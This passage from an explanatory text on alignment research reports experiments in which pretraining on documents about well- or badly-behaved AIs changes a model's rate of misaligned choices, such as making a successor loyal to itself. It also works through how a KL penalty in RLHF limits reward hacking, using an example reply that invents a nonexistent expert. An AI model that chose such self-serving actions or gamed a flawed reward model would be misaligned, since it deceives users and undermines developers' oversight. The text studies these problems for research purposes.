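The human-written documents mostly made the model incoherent. Perhaps a model learns only about villains from a villain's speech, but learns that the assistant is a villain when the text is a villainous answer to a user's question. Vetter and colleagues suggest something close to this, but they could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or some feature of machine-written text made the difference. Answers written by people in the same form would help separate these explanations.

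### How texts about AI affect an AI's choices

Texts that describe how AIs behave might influence a model even without showing it an answer to copy. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The third was trained on ordinary text plus machine-written articles, stories and lectures about AIs behaving badly, and the fourth on ordinary text plus similar material about AIs behaving well. The added material made up about 1% of the training for each of these two models.

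Before any training as an assistant, each model answered questions that described a dangerous situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers or to the AI itself. The added documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

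| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra texts about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column shows that the good examples did more than supply answers to familiar questions. Guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the model trained on ordinary text did only slightly better than chance, and the model trained with extra bad examples was almost exactly at chance on the article questions. The evidence that good examples help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that existing writing about dangerous AI makes models dangerous.

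The benefit lasted through further training as an assistant. With a prompt that also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it. Many of the documents about well-behaved AIs also described an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it, so they may have worked partly because they included reasons, like the examples with explanations that helped in Kutasov and colleagues' work.

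Choosing between two written options is very different from acting. The models were too weak for realistic tasks with tools, and the researchers trained each version only once because of the cost. Training on the good documents also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained them on harmful examples.

### The case for staying close to human conduct

A model that accurately imitates ordinary people would seldom do anything extraordinary. If one person in a million would give a certain disastrous answer to a question, the model would give it about one time in a million. Imitation training doesn't reward unusual replies that fool a judge, whereas training with a reward model does, and reward models make many mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted which of two replies a new group of contractors would prefer only about 70% of the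 time.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore kept some imitation in the reinforcement learning. They subtracted a penalty when the model's choices moved away from those of the demonstrations-only model. If P₀ is the original probability of a reply, r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible balance gives each reply the probability

P(reply) ∝ P₀(reply) × e^(r / β)

Suppose the man with the funeral speech could also get a third reply, which quotes a grief expert who does not exist. Only one person in a million would write it, but the reward model gives it a score of 10, compared with 2 for the considerate reply and 0 for the careless one.

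| Training | Careless | Considerate | Invented expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Strong penalty (β = 1) | 54.2% | 44.5% | 1.3% |
| Weaker penalty (β = 0.5) | 0.2% | 1.1% | 98.7% |

With the strong penalty, the reward makes the model considerate far more often, while imitation keeps replies with the invented expert rare. Halving the penalty makes those replies common, because the reward model mistakenly scores them too high. Without that mistake, the weaker penalty would have been better, with considerate replies 86% of the time.

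The protection depends on the people the model imitates. It doesn't stop the model from copying the careless replies that most of them write, and it weakens once an error has put the model in a situation they never faced. Imitation also tends to limit a model to what its demonstrators could do. Askell and colleagues raise this concern about prompts that show a model how to behave, and give honesty as an example. An assistant that copies a humble expert will admit to the gaps in the expert's knowledge, when it should admit to the gaps in its own.
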